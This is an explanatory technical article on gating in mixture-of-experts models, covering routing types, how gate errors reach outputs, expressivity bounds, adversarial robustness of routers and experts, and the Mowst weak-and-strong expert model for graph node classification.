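# Gating mechanisms that route each input to one of several sub-networks: expressivity, reliability signals and unreliable routing

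## How a gate chooses between branches, and how its errors reach the output

In machine learning, a gate is a rule that assigns each input to one of several parallel sub-networks, or sets how much each sub-network contributes to the output. The sub-networks are called branches or experts, and much of the literature calls the gate a router. A model with several experts and a gate is a mixture of experts (MoE). Gates work at very different scales. In many large language models, a gate inside a layer picks a few experts for each token, the word or word fragment processed at one step. In fraud detection, a gate may determine whether the model uses an account's connections as evidence. Routers also choose between whole language models, sending easy questions to a cheap model and hard questions to an expensive one.

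A gate that runs only a few branches on each input saves computation, because the model uses only a small part of its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) at any one time. Gating can also expand the set of functions a model can represent, called its expressivity. Suppose one branch outputs x and the other outputs −x. A gate that picks the branch by the sign of x gives the absolute value |x| exactly, which no fixed weighted average of the two can do, because the graph of every such average is a straight line. But if the gate picks the wrong branch at x = 3, the model returns −3, which is off by 6, even though both branches work as designed.

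The standard formulation goes back to *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991), which trained a gating network together with several small experts so that each expert came to handle part of the data. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) turned the idea into a layer that fits inside a larger network, with up to thousands of experts, only a few of which run on each input.

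### Soft, hard and top-k routing

Write f₁(x), …, fₙ(x) for the outputs of n experts on an input x, and g₁(x), …, gₙ(x) for the gate's weights, which are never negative and add up to one. The output is

y(x) = g₁(x) f₁(x) + … + gₙ(x) fₙ(x).

The kinds of routing differ only in the weights they allow. In soft routing every expert can receive some weight. The usual recipe computes a score sᵢ for each expert, typically by multiplying the input by a trainable matrix, and converts the scores into weights with the softmax function:

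gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)).

Hard routing gives one expert a weight of 1 and all the others 0. Top-k routing lies between soft and hard routing. It keeps the k highest scores, replaces the rest with minus infinity and then applies the softmax, so only k experts have to run. With four experts and scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, soft routing gives weights of about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. Top-2 routing gives the two highest-scoring experts about 0.73 and 0.27, and hard routing gives the highest-scoring expert a weight of 1.

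Large language models use top-k gating. According to *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-30B-A3B runs 8 of 128 experts in each layer, and GPT-OSS-20B runs 4 of 32. *Tying the Loop* (2026) reports larger pools, with 256 experts in DeepSeek-V3 and 384 in Kimi-K2.

With hard and top-k routing, unlike soft routing, the output can jump. When two experts are tied for the last place in the top k, an arbitrarily small change in the input can swap one for the other. Tied experts have equal weights, so the jump equals that weight times the difference between their outputs. Shazeer and colleagues called these jumps "theoretically scary discontinuities" but had not yet seen them cause trouble in practice. The |x| model suggests that trouble is more likely when the branches' outputs differ at the point where the gate switches. Its gate is hard, but its output never jumps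 because both branches give the same output at that point.

### Why one treatment for every node can fail

Several systems in this field work on graphs. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as papers joined by citations or accounts joined by shared devices. Each node has features, such as the words in a paper, and often a label that the model has to predict. A graph neural network (GNN) makes predictions about a node from its own features and those of its neighbours. In the simplest designs, each layer averages the neighbours' features and applies a learned transformation to the result. Stacking layers brings in information from neighbours of neighbours.

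Averaging helps when connected nodes tend to share a label, which is called homophily. Heterophily is the tendency of connected nodes to have different labels. A common measure of a node's homophily is the share of its neighbours that have its label. *Demystifying Structural Disparity in Graph Neural Networks* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) counts a node as homophilic if that share exceeds one half.

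A GNN can handle either pattern if the whole graph follows it, but mixing the two causes errors. Suppose two classes have features centred on +1 and −1. The neighbours of a +1 node average 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 if 80% of them share its class, but −0.6 if only 20% do. Two nodes with the same class and the same features can therefore have neighbour averages with opposite signs. A classifier that has learned from the majority of nodes that a positive average means the +1 class will misclassify the minority.

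Real graphs mix homophilic and heterophilic nodes. Mao and colleagues found both in each of the four graphs they studied, two mostly homophilic and two mostly heterophilic. They then compared a standard GNN with models that use only a node's own features when predicting. One of these feature-only models had learned to imitate a GNN's predictions and performed about as well as GNNs overall, which makes the comparison fairer. On the homophilic graphs, the GNN did better on homophilic nodes, and the feature-only models did better on nodes where at most 40% of the neighbours shared the node's label. On the heterophilic graphs the pattern often reversed, although on one of them, Chameleon, the plain feature-only network did worse than the GNN on both kinds of node.

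So overall accuracy can hide a group of nodes for which the neighbours do harm, and a model that treats every node alike cannot protect them. *Mixture of Weak & Strong Experts on Graphs* (Zeng, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) similarly criticises common GNN designs for fixing settings, such as the number of steps to look outward, once for the whole graph. A gate that works node by node is an obvious remedy, but a node's homophily depends on the labels the model is supposed to predict. Choi, Choi and Kim (2025), in *Adaptive Branch Specialization in Spectral-Spatial Graph Neural Networks for Certified Robustness*, suggest estimating homophily from predicted labels, but errors in those labels then carry over into the estimate.

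### What a gate can read

Any quantity that a gate uses as evidence of which branch to rely on is a reliability signal. Four kinds matter most here.

- **Input features.** The router of a language model computes its scores from the token's internal representation, and Yue and Zhang (2026), in *Gate the Filter, Not the Message*, route the nodes of a graph by their processed features in much the same way.
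- **A branch's confidence.** Zeng and colleagues run a small network on the node's own features and rely on it more, and on a GNN less, the more unevenly the small network spreads its probability over the classes.
- **Gradient size.** Choi and colleagues measure how steeply a branch's training loss responds to small changes in the edges or the features, and feed the result to the gate as a sign of fragility.
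- **Node degree.** Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim (2026), in *When Is a Relation Worth Trusting?*, count a node's neighbours under one type of connection and ignore that type if there are too few.

Confidence is useful to a gate only if the numbers mean something, and the usual standard for that is calibration: agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For a model f that outputs the probability of a positive label, the condition is

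P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p for every p.

If a model is calibrated, then, for example, 70% of the inputs to which it gives a probability of 0.7 should turn out positive. A calibrated signal can still be uninformative. If 60% of all cases are positive, a model that always outputs 0.6 is perfectly calibrated but gives the gate no information about which inputs the model handles well. A model calibrated on its training data may also become miscalibrated under distribution shift, when the data in use differ from the training data.

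### How a change in the gate reaches the output

Take two branches with outputs a and b, and a gate that gives weight g to a and 1 − g to b:

z = g·a + (1 − g)·b.

Now let the input change, through noise, a shift in the data or an attack. The new values are a′, b′ and g′, and the new output is z′ = g′·a′ + (1 − g′)·b′. Add and subtract g′·a + (1 − g′)·b, which is the output that the new gate would give with the old branches, and the difference splits into three parts:

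z′ − z = g′(a′ − a) + (1 − g′)(b′ − b) + (g′ − g)(a − b).

This is exact for changes of any size. The terms with a′ − a and b′ − b are the branches' own errors, each weighted by the new gate. The remaining term, the gate's contribution, is the change in the gate times the branch disagreement, a − b.

Suppose the sign of the output determines the predicted class, the branch outputs are a = 2 and b = −1, and the gate weight is 0.8. The output is 0.8·2 + 0.2·(−1) = 1.4. If a disturbance moves the gate weight to 0.3 without changing either branch, the output becomes 0.3·2 + 0.7·(−1) = −0.1, and the predicted class flips. The identity gives the same change in output, (0.3 − 0.8)·(2 − (−1)) = −1.5. If b had been 1.5, the same change in the gate would have lowered the output by only 0.25, and no change in the gate could have flipped the class, since any weighted average of 2 and 1.5 is positive.

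With any number of classes, if both branches rank the same class highest, so does every weighted average of their scores. This is guaranteed only when the gate applies a single weight to all of a branch's scores. A separate weight for each score lets the model represent more functions but removes the guarantee. Suppose branch A gives 2 to "cat" and 1 to "dog", while branch B gives 10 and 9. Both favour "cat", but a gate with separate weights could take the "cat" score from A and the "dog" score from B. The model would then answer "dog", because 9 is higher than 2.

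When the branches change as well, the share of the output change attributed to the gate is partly a convention. If a falls to 1.5 and b to −1.2 while the gate moves from 0.8 to 0.3 as before, the output changes by −1.79, and the identity attributes −1.5 of that to the gate. An equally valid version weights the branch changes by the old gate and multiplies the gate change by the new disagreement, 2.7, which attributes −1.35 to the gate. Both versions are exact, and the difference between them becomes negligible for small disturbances.

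The small-change version also shows which inputs are most exposed. Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts*, bound how fast the output of a soft mixture can change as its input changes. The bound has one term for the experts' own sensitivity and another for the router's. With two experts and linear scores s₁·x and s₂·x, the router's term is the size of

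g(1 − g)·(f₁ − f₂)·(s₁ − s₂).

The factor g(1 − g) is largest, at one quarter, when the gate is evenly split, and falls to about 0.01 when the gate gives one expert 99% of the weight. A soft mixture is therefore most sensitive to gate errors where the gate is close to evenly split and the experts disagree. *Toward Calibrated Mixture-of-Experts Under Distribution Shift* (Wong, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) finds the same pattern for calibration, where the inputs with the most leverage are those on which several experts have substantial weight and make different predictions. In hard routing, the gate's weight is 0 or 1, so a small disturbance has no effect through the gate unless it crosses a routing boundary, in which case the output changes by the full a − b.

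With more than two branches, the gate's contribution is the sum of each weight's change times that branch's output. Because the weight changes add up to zero, this sum is zero when all the branches give the same output. That may be why real mixtures sometimes tolerate substantial rerouting. Puigcerver and colleagues found that attacks on image classifiers very often changed which experts the model used, yet the mixtures were still more robust than single networks that used the same amount of computation. They attribute this to redundancy among the experts.

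However, redundancy also makes the gate useless, because if a and b are equal, its choice doesn't change the output. A gate can help only when the branches disagree, and training can produce more or less disagreement. Jacobs and colleagues pointed out that if training scores only the blended output, each expert learns to cancel whatever error the others leave. For example, experts that output 5 and −3 can average to the correct answer of 1 although neither is close to it, and each shift of 0.1 in the weights then moves the output by 0.8. They preferred an error measure that compares each expert's output with the whole target answer. This encourages the experts to divide the cases between them, and it requires the expert in charge of a case to be right without help from the rest.

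### An uninformative signal, a manipulated signal, a bad branch

A gated model can give a wrong answer for different reasons. The gate's signal may carry no information about which branch is better, or someone may have altered it. Even if the gate picks the best branch available, that branch may still fail.

An uninformative signal gives the gate the wrong weight even if nothing changes between one input and the next. The identity still applies when we compare the actual weight g with the best possible weight q and keep the branches fixed, and the loss is then (g − q)(a − b). Yoon and colleagues made a similar comparison inside trained language models. They took correct solutions to mathematics problems that a model had written itself. At each token, they replaced the router's choice of experts in one layer with 32 sampled alternatives of the same size, and recorded how much probability each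 alternative gave to the next token in the solution.

In the final layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, how often the router made the best choice depended on how hard the token was. When the alternatives gave the right token an average probability above 90%, the router's choice was the best of the 33 options about half the time. When that average was 50% or less (7% of tokens), the router's choice was best only 0.8% of the time, compared with 3% for a random pick. The best alternative raised the probability of the right token from 40% to 61% on average. Some of that gain is hindsight, since the best of 33 options will look good under almost any router. The rankings are harder to attribute to hindsight, and on the hard tokens the router's choice was in the top ten 37% of the time, compared with 30% for a random pick.

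Yoon and colleagues trace the problem to how these models learn. Choosing 8 experts out of 128 allows more than a trillion combinations, but training computes the loss only for the combination the router picked. An expert outside that combination produces no output for the token, so training gives the router no signal that the expert would have done better. Retraining only the final layer's router, with every expert frozen, changed two models' results on competition mathematics. At least some of the failure therefore comes from the routing rather than from weak experts.

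An uninformative gate need not increase error much. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) trained language models of about 80 million parameters with several kinds of router and compared their perplexity, a measure of prediction error on text for which lower is better. A standard learned router reached 32.8, and the best of their own more compact learned routers reached 33.9. Hash routing, which assigns each token by its position and ignores its content, reached 36.0. This result comes from a single training run of a small model, so the exact gap is uncertain, but it is surprisingly narrow for a gate that ignores content. A likely reason is that the experts adapted to the arbitrary assignments during training. They cannot adapt this way when a gate's signal loses its meaning after training.

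An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that, unlike noise, is chosen to make the model fail. The attacker looks for the worst case, which is the change δ that maximises the loss on x + δ while the size of δ stays within a budget ε. For images, the budget usually limits how much any pixel's value may change. For graphs, Choi and colleagues allow the attacker to add or remove up to a set number of edges and to shift each feature by at most ε.

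A signal can be accurate on ordinary data and still be easy to forge. With the degree gate of Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim, we can count the edges a fraudster would have to change. Suppose the gate admits a type of connection only for nodes with at least five neighbours of that type. A fraudster with two neighbours has to add three edges to open the gate, and one with seven has to delete three to close it. Whether the signal is safe then depends on how hard it is to change an edge, which tests on clean data don't measure. Reviewing a popular product creates edges with almost no effort, whereas reusing an aged account is difficult.

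A bad branch can cause errors that a better gate cannot fix. In the earlier example with a = 2, b = −1 and a gate weight of 0.8, if a falls to −1 and the weight stays the same, the output drops from 1.4 to −1. Both branches now give the wrong sign, so every possible weight gives the wrong class.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts*, tried to measure how much of a mixture's weakness lies in its experts. They designed some perturbations to change only the router's weights and others to change only the experts' outputs, which matches the split in the identity. Their mixture of four image classifiers was 92% accurate on clean images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. A standard attack reduced accuracy to 55% when aimed at the router and to 3% when aimed at the experts.

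The experts look much weaker than the router, but the figures do not separate the two effects. Zhang and colleagues fed every perturbation to both the router and the experts, whichever it was aimed at, so the experts may account for some of the fall to 55% under the attack on the router. For the same reason, the 53% accuracy under an attack aimed at the whole model overstates its robustness. Perturbations aimed at the experts changed the same images and also passed through the whole model, and they cut its accuracy to 3%.

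## What routing adds to a mixture-of-experts layer

Routing can let a layer compute functions that no fixed mixture of its branches can. For example, a hard gate computes |x| exactly from the branches x and −x by choosing x when the input is positive and −x when it is negative. A fixed mixture of these branches with weights w and 1 − w outputs (2w − 1)x. For inputs between −1 and 1, this differs from |x| by at least 1 at one of the endpoints, so the mixture's worst-case error is never lower than that of a model that always outputs 0.

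Soft routing can closely approximate |x|. If the branches x and −x have scores cx and −cx, the softmax-weighted output is x·tanh(cx), where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The largest difference from |x| is about 0.28/c, so with c = 10 the error never exceeds 0.03.

A gated model can express more than a fixed mixture because it multiplies each expert's output by a weight that also depends on the input, whereas a fixed mixture adds the outputs in constant proportions. He, Yang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts*, using the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). A gate that gives weight σ(x) to an expert that outputs σ(x), and the remaining weight to an expert that outputs 0, produces σ(x)². No fixed average of finitely many experts of the form c₀ + c₁σ(ax + b) can produce σ(x)².

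Routing makes even experts that ignore the input useful. A fixed average of such constant experts is still a constant, but a soft gate with linear scores can combine enough of them to approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region. He et al. prove that top-k routing keeps this property for every k. On the interval from 0 to 1, if the target's slope never exceeds L, the best single constant may be off by L/2, while top-1 routing among eight constants gets within L/16. The number of experts required by their guarantee rises steeply with the number of input coordinates, and with ten coordinates it takes 1,024 constant experts to halve the error of a single one.

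Routing helps more capable experts when they specialise. Suppose each of two experts adds 0.01 to the overall squared error on its own half of the inputs, but would add 1 on the other half. Correct routing gives a total squared error of 0.02. By He and colleagues' bound, every fixed mixture has a squared error of at least 0.2, because any weight that gives a low error on one half gives a high error on the other.

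An ordinary network can compute |x| without a gate, as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The benefit of adding a gate always depends on the given set of branches and the amount of computation allowed per input.

### Patches and paths

In *On the Expressive Power of Mixture-of-Experts for Structured Complex Tasks*, Wang and E (2025) study how much routing adds when the experts are neural networks. Their layer has a linear gate, top-1 routing and N experts. Each expert is a small ReLU network, whose units compute a weighted sum and replace negative results with zero.

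Their result for shallow networks concerns data that lie on a low-dimensional surface inside a high-dimensional space. Photographs of a rotating object, for example, have thousands of pixels, but a single angle determines all of them. If N overlapping patches cover the surface, and each is simple enough to describe with d coordinates, then some two-layer mixture with N experts in each layer has an error no larger than the worst expert's error on its own patch.

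If each expert has m units per layer and the target has κ continuous derivatives, the error bound shrinks roughly as m^(−κ/d), but never faster than m^(−1/2). The classical bound for a shallow dense network, which runs all its units on every input, replaces d with D, the full number of input coordinates. With κ = 1, d = 2 and D = 100, halving the bound requires making each expert 4 times as wide, or the dense network 2¹⁰⁰ times as wide.

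That comparison overstates the mixture's advantage, because the classical bound ignores the low-dimensional surface. Wang and E acknowledge that earlier work had already proved that dense networks can exploit such surfaces too, under stronger assumptions about their shape. The mixture's advantage in computation is more secure. A dense network has to represent all N patches at once, so for similar accuracy it uses about N times as many parameters on each input.

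The harder part of the proof is the routing, because a linear gate draws only flat boundaries and the patches may be curved. The first layer therefore approximates N smooth, nonnegative functions, one for each patch. Each function is zero outside its patch, and together they add up to 1 at every point. The gate in the next layer picks the function with the largest approximated value. Because the true values add up to 1, the largest of them is at least 1/N. If every approximation is off by less than 1/(2N), the true value of the function that the gate picks must be above zero, so the input lies in that function's patch and the routing is exact even though the first layer is approximate. A gate with its own hidden layer could draw the curved boundaries itself, and one mixture-of-experts layer would be enough.

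Adding layers multiplies the number of paths an input can take. With four experts in each of three layers, 12 experts give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 paths. Wang and E prove that these paths can all compute different functions if the target function has the right structure. The input must split into L blocks, each block must fall into one of N regions, and a separate sub-function must handle each region. The N·L sub-functions then combine into N^L pieces. In their illustration, three kinds of mathematics and three languages make nine tasks, such as solving an algebra problem in French.

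The proof stacks one two-layer construction per block. With linear gates, 64 pieces take six layers of four experts, because each routing decision needs a preparatory layer. Nonlinear gates would reduce this to three layers. In both cases, 12 sub-functions determine all 64 pieces, so the pieces cannot be 64 unrelated functions. The theorem does not cover a task like French algebra if the task requires a skill that is not a combination of the French part and the algebra part.

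Wang and E also trained small models on a function with nine pieces, arranged as a 3 × 3 grid of squares. They compared two layers of three experts each with a single layer of six. With 16 hidden units per expert, the two models did about equally well, but with 128 units the two-layer model's error was about 18 times lower. They attribute the difference to the single-layer model's limited expressive power. Training or overfitting must also account for some of it, because the single-layer model's error more than doubled between 32 and 128 units, although wider experts can represent everything narrower ones can.

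Their other experiment is weaker evidence. The error of a four-expert mixture stayed flat as they raised the number of input coordinates from 16 to 128, but the added coordinates were always zero, so they could not have affected any network's output.

### Counting the regions

A ReLU network computes a piecewise linear function, whose graph consists of flat pieces that meet along creases. The number of pieces, or linear regions, is a common measure of how complicated a function the network can represent. In *Sparsity is Combinatorial Depth*, Su, Gong and colleagues (2026) work out how top-k routing affects the maximum number of regions.

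In a dense layer, each ReLU unit contributes one flat boundary. With d input coordinates, H such boundaries create at most

Φ(H, d) = C(H, 0) + C(H, 1) + … + C(H, d)

regions, where C(H, j) is the number of ways to choose j things from H. Three lines, for example, cut a plane into at most seven regions.

Routing adds a partition of its own. A set of k experts is active where each of its scores beats every score outside the set, which is also where the set has the largest total score. If zᵢ(x) is the score of expert i, the winning total is

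S(x) = the maximum, over all sets I of k experts, of the sum of zᵢ(x) for i in I.

Tropical geometry is the study of formulas like this one. It replaces addition with taking the maximum, and multiplication with addition. In that arithmetic, S(x) is a polynomial with one term for each set of k experts, and the routing boundaries lie where two terms tie for the maximum. There are therefore C(N, k) possible active sets, or 28 when choosing 2 of 8 experts.

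| Experts | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 28 | 70 |
| 16 | 16 | 120 | 1,820 |
| 32 | 32 | 496 | 35,960 |

If a router selects k experts for each input, doubling a large pool of experts while keeping k fixed multiplies the number of possible expert combinations by about 2^k. For a fixed pool, the number of combinations rises until k is half the number of experts, then falls, reaching 1 when every expert runs.

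Inside each routing region, the k active experts have kH units in total, so Su and colleagues derive a maximum of C(N, k)·Φ(kH, d) linear regions. They compare three models with five input coordinates and 20 active units per input. A dense layer has at most 21,700 regions. For top-1 routing among 16 experts of 20 units, the maximum is 347,200. For top-4 routing among 16 experts of 5 units, it is 39.5 million, although this model stores only a quarter as many units as the top-1 model. By this measure, splitting experts into smaller ones and running more of them increases expressivity without adding computation.

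These figures are upper bounds, and a real layer may fall far below them. Suppose a layer has eight experts, top-2 routing and a single input coordinate x, and each expert's score is a constant times x. The router picks the experts with the two largest constants when x is positive and the two smallest when x is negative, so only 2 of the 28 sets ever run. If the input has at least as many coordinates as there are experts, all the sets are reachable, because suitable router weights can then produce any combination of scores. Large language models usually meet this condition, with thousands of coordinates per token and at most a few hundred experts.

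The formula also counts the same boundaries repeatedly. An expert belongs to many active sets, and the formula counts all its boundaries in each one, but a given crease in a one-dimensional function lies in only one routing region. Eight experts with ten units each have at most 80 creases on a line. Even a router with constant terms in its scores can switch at no more than 28 points, one for each pair of experts, so the function has at most 109 pieces. The formula gives 28 × 21 = 588. Su and colleagues present a matching lower bound, but this example shows it cannot hold in general. Their count also treats the output as a plain sum of the active experts. With k above 1, softmax weights vary inside each region, so the output there is no longer linear.

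The number of sets that matter in practice depends on where the data lie. Su and colleagues argue that the combinatorial gain survives on low-dimensional data, but their theorem assumes that the data, projected onto a sphere around the origin, cover a positive share of its surface. Data of much lower dimension than the input space cover a zero share, just as a curve has no area, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, even though they are the case of most interest.

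Their analysis of off-centre data is more useful. The choice made by a router without constant terms depends only on the direction of its input, and data far from the origin all lie in nearly the same direction. With three coordinates, doubling the distance of the data from the origin cuts the share of directions they cover to about a quarter. Most of the possible sets of experts may then never run.

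### When the boundaries are in the wrong place

More regions help only if the gate puts them where they are needed. He and colleagues make this precise by bounding the squared error of a learned mixture with a sum of three parts. The approximation error is what would remain with ideal versions of the experts and the best gate of the chosen type. The expert error reflects how far the actual experts are from those ideals. The remaining part is the cost of learning the gate from limited data. For N experts, d input coordinates and n training examples, a soft gate with linear scores has a learning cost proportional to

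(N·d/n)·log(N·d·n).

Doubling the number of experts slightly more than doubles this term, so extra experts help only if they reduce the approximation error by more than the term grows.

An ideal gate sends each input to the expert whose output is closest to the truth, which divides the inputs into regions, one for each expert. The approximation error is at most a constant times the sum of two quantities: the experts' errors on their own regions, and the squared distance between the gate's weights and this ideal assignment. If the gate cannot represent these regions, error remains even when the experts are excellent.

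Suppose one expert is best inside a circle at the centre of a disk and another is best in the ring around it. A linear gate between two experts can only divide the disk with a straight line. If the inner circle holds half the area, the best line sends about 39% of the disk to the wrong expert. He et al. show that sharper scores do not remove the error, even for inputs away from the circle's edge. A gate whose scores include squares of the coordinates can represent the circle and brings the error close to zero. A linear gate could instead enclose the centre in a polygon if several experts learned the same function for the ring, but it would use the extra experts only to shape the boundary.

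Nobody usually knows the shape of the regions in advance. For this situation He and colleagues propose a gate built from Gaussian kernels, bell-shaped functions that fade with distance. They lay a grid of points over the input space and give each grid point c its own weight w_{j,c} for every expert j. The gate's weight for expert j at input x is

g_j(x) = Σ_c w_{j,c}·φ(x, c) / Σ_c φ(x, c), with φ(x, c) = exp(−‖x − c‖²/(2s²)),

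where s is between half the grid spacing and the full spacing. Nearby grid points dominate the average, so the gate can follow a boundary of almost any shape, provided that it isn't too convoluted. It can also assign a blend of experts to a region.

The grid needs a lot of data because the model has to learn weights for every grid point. At a spacing of 0.1 on inputs between 0 and 1, the grid has 121 points with two coordinates and nearly 26 billion with ten. A linear gate for eight experts and ten coordinates has only 77 free parameters.

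In simulations by He and colleagues, the linear gate did better with straight boundaries and the kernel gate did better with more irregular ones. With straight boundaries and 200 observations, the squared error in the gate's weights was 0.006 for the linear gate and 0.026 for the kernel gate. With more irregular boundaries and 500 observations, it was 0.339 for the linear gate and 0.267 for the kernel gate. Doubling the data barely changed the kernel gate's error, so in that test it only partly corrected the mismatch between the gate and the boundaries. When the shape of the boundaries is unknown, He and colleagues recommend fitting several types of gate and choosing between them on separate data, which adds an error of order log(number of types)/n.

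Top-1 routing can be inaccurate even when its boundaries are correct. If the right answer is 0 and two experts output 1 and −1, top-1 routing is off by 1 whichever expert it picks, while an equal blend is exact. He et al. prove that wherever a blend beats the best single expert, top-1 routing has an error that no amount of data removes. Running several experts per input avoids this problem, but the answer then depends on their errors cancelling and on the gate weighting them correctly.

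Adding a shared expert, which runs on every input alongside the routed ones, can help when the routed experts can't fit part of the target. In one example, the target is a linear trend plus a periodic pattern that differs between two regions, and the routed experts can fit only periodic functions. If a shared expert fits the trend, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. Without one, it falls no faster than 1/√n, so a hundred times as much data cuts it at most tenfold. This gap would disappear if the routed experts could also fit a straight line.

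### Finding the gate and keeping it stable

The results on patches, paths and regions concern what some choice of weights can achieve. Wang and E leave open whether ordinary training finds such weights. The question is hard for real mixtures because top-k selection is not differentiable and training usually includes an additional objective that spreads the work across experts.

He and colleagues do have a guarantee for learning the gate, but it applies to a different procedure, which lays a fine grid over all possible gate parameters and weights each candidate gate by how well it predicts. With 77 parameters and ten values for each, the grid contains 10⁷⁷ candidates, and they offer the method only as a theoretical benchmark. They also take the experts' progress as given, but in practice the gate affects it by deciding which examples each expert learns from. Yoon and colleagues found poor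 routing choices in trained language models, which suggests that the gap between a possible gate and a learned one matters.

Stability near the boundaries depends on where training puts them. If the gate for |x| switches at 0.5 instead of 0, the model returns −x for inputs between 0 and 0.5, and its output jumps by 1 at the switch. Accurate experts keep the jump small, but only if the gate switches where both are accurate. Where two continuous experts are equally close to the true value, their outputs either agree or lie on opposite sides of it, so the jump is at most twice their error. Wang and E's construction has a similar safeguard, because neighbouring experts approximate the same function where their patches overlap.

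For top-k gates, He and colleagues can bound the effect of a small change in the gate's parameters only on average over the inputs. They must assume that the scores of different experts have clearly different slopes and that the data are not concentrated near the boundaries where the selected experts change. Under those conditions, a small change reroutes few inputs. No such bound holds for the worst input, because the gate's weights can jump at a boundary. The average bound is informative about ordinary data, but an attacker can search for inputs near a boundary.

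## A gate that trusts a simple classifier when it is confident

The theoretical results on patches and regions assume a gate that takes the whole input. In Mowst (mixture of weak and strong experts), which Zeng and colleagues designed to classify the nodes of a graph, the gate takes only the weak expert's prediction. The weak expert is a small network that uses only a node's own features. The strong expert is a GNN, which gets more weight the less confident the weak expert is.

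### From a prediction to a weight

To classify a node, Mowst first runs the feature-only network, which outputs a list p of class probabilities. Mowst then computes a confidence C(p) between 0 and 1 and draws a random number in the same range. If the number is below C(p), Mowst returns p and skips the GNN. Otherwise it runs the GNN and returns its prediction r. A node with a confidence of 0.7 therefore gets the feature-only prediction in 70% of runs, and its predicted class can change between runs if the two networks predict different classes.

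Training minimises the loss that this procedure incurs on average. For a node with true label y, the expected loss is

C(p)·ℓ(p, y) + (1 − C(p))·ℓ(r, y),

where ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true class. Each expert has to match the label without help from the other, as Jacobs and colleagues recommended. A variant called Mowst* instead blends the predictions into C(p)·p + (1 − C(p))·r and scores the blend. Suppose the confidence is 0.5 and the experts give the true class 0.9 and 0.5. The expected loss is then 0.40, while the blend gives the true class 0.7 and has a loss of 0.36. Blending never gives a higher loss, but Mowst* has to run both experts on every node.

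The confidence depends only on the dispersion of p, which measures how far the probabilities are from a uniform guess. For n classes, Zeng and colleagues use two measures:

- variance: D(p) = (p₁ − 1/n)² + … + (pₙ − 1/n)²
- negative entropy: D(p) = log n + p₁ log p₁ + … + pₙ log pₙ

Both dispersion measures are zero for a uniform guess and positive otherwise. A second function G turns the dispersion into a confidence, C(p) = G(D(p)). G must never decrease as dispersion grows, must be 0 at zero dispersion, and must be above 0 and at most 1 everywhere else. A designer can fix G by hand, but in the main experiments another small network learned it from the two measures. A simple example with two classes is to double the variance, which gives C = (2p − 1)², where p is now the probability of one class. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.99 then give confidences of 0.04, 0.64 and 0.96. A probability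 of 0.9 for the wrong class also gives 0.64, because dispersion does not depend on which class the network favours.

### How training sets the confidence

Zeng and colleagues analyse what the feature-only network learns when the GNN is held fixed. They take a group of nodes with identical features, which the feature-only network cannot tell apart and must treat alike. If its average loss on the group is L(p) and the GNN's is μ, the only part of the expected loss that it can change is

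C(p)·(L(p) − μ).

Suppose there are two classes and 90% of the group share a label. The feature-only network does best by giving that label a probability of 0.9, for a loss of

−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ 0.325.

If the GNN's loss is 0.2, the bracket is positive whatever the feature-only network predicts. The product is then lowest when the confidence is zero, so training pushes the prediction to 50–50 and the GNN handles the whole group. If the GNN's loss is 0.5, the bracket is negative for predictions near 0.9, so a positive confidence lowers the total loss. By the theorem, the best prediction lies between 0.9 and about 0.993, the point where the feature-only network's loss also reaches 0.5.

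With C = (2p − 1)², the best prediction is about 0.94, which gives a confidence of 0.78. So the network assigns a probability of 94% to a label that only 90% of the nodes have. This slight overestimate raises the network's own loss, but it also gives the network more weight on nodes where it beats the GNN. The signal can therefore be miscalibrated even on the training data. The size of the error depends on G. If any nonzero dispersion counts as full confidence, overestimating has no benefit and the best prediction is exactly 0.9.

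The gate also favours the GNN. In the same group, a GNN with a loss of 0.32 gets all the weight, but one with a loss of 0.33 still gets about 35% under the same confidence function. Zeng and colleagues want this bias because GNNs are harder to train, so one that is behind early on may catch up, and because GNNs tend to generalise better to new nodes. Computing the confidence from the GNN's prediction instead would reverse the bias.

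The assumption of identical features suits some graphs better than others. In Penn94, a network of university students, each node has only five features, such as major, year and dormitory, so exact matches between nodes are plausible. In ogbn-arxiv, a citation network, each paper has 128 numbers averaged from word representations, so exact matches should be rare. A large enough feature-only network could therefore memorise the training labels and beat the GNN on the training nodes, even if features are weak predictors of new nodes' labels.

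An expert that overfits looks reliable on its training nodes, so a gate that learns from those nodes gives it too much weight. *Mixture of Scope Experts at Test* (Deng, Kannan and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem in mixtures of GNNs of different depths by training the experts separately, then training the gate on labelled nodes held back from the experts. Mowst instead trains its feature-only network and learned confidence function together on the same nodes.

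### Splitting the graph and filtering out noise

Mowst trains its experts in turn, updating one until it converges while the other stays fixed. At the start, the GNN's predictions are nearly random, so the feature-only network becomes confident wherever the features are informative. The GNN then trains with each node weighted by 1 − C, so the remaining nodes count most. By the next round, the GNN does better than the feature-only network on many of those nodes, and the feature-only network's confidence there falls to zero. Repeating this can divide the graph between the experts without labels for which expert suits each node.

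The division was clearest on Penn94, where the confidences formed two clusters, near 0 and near 0.8. On pokec, a Slovak social network, they formed a single peak around 0.2. These results come from Mowst*, which updates both experts at once, so the pattern does not depend on training the experts in turn. With the original Mowst loss, however, training them jointly instead of in turn lowered accuracy from 54.62% to 53.47% on Flickr, a graph of related photographs, and by 0.5 points or less on two other graphs.

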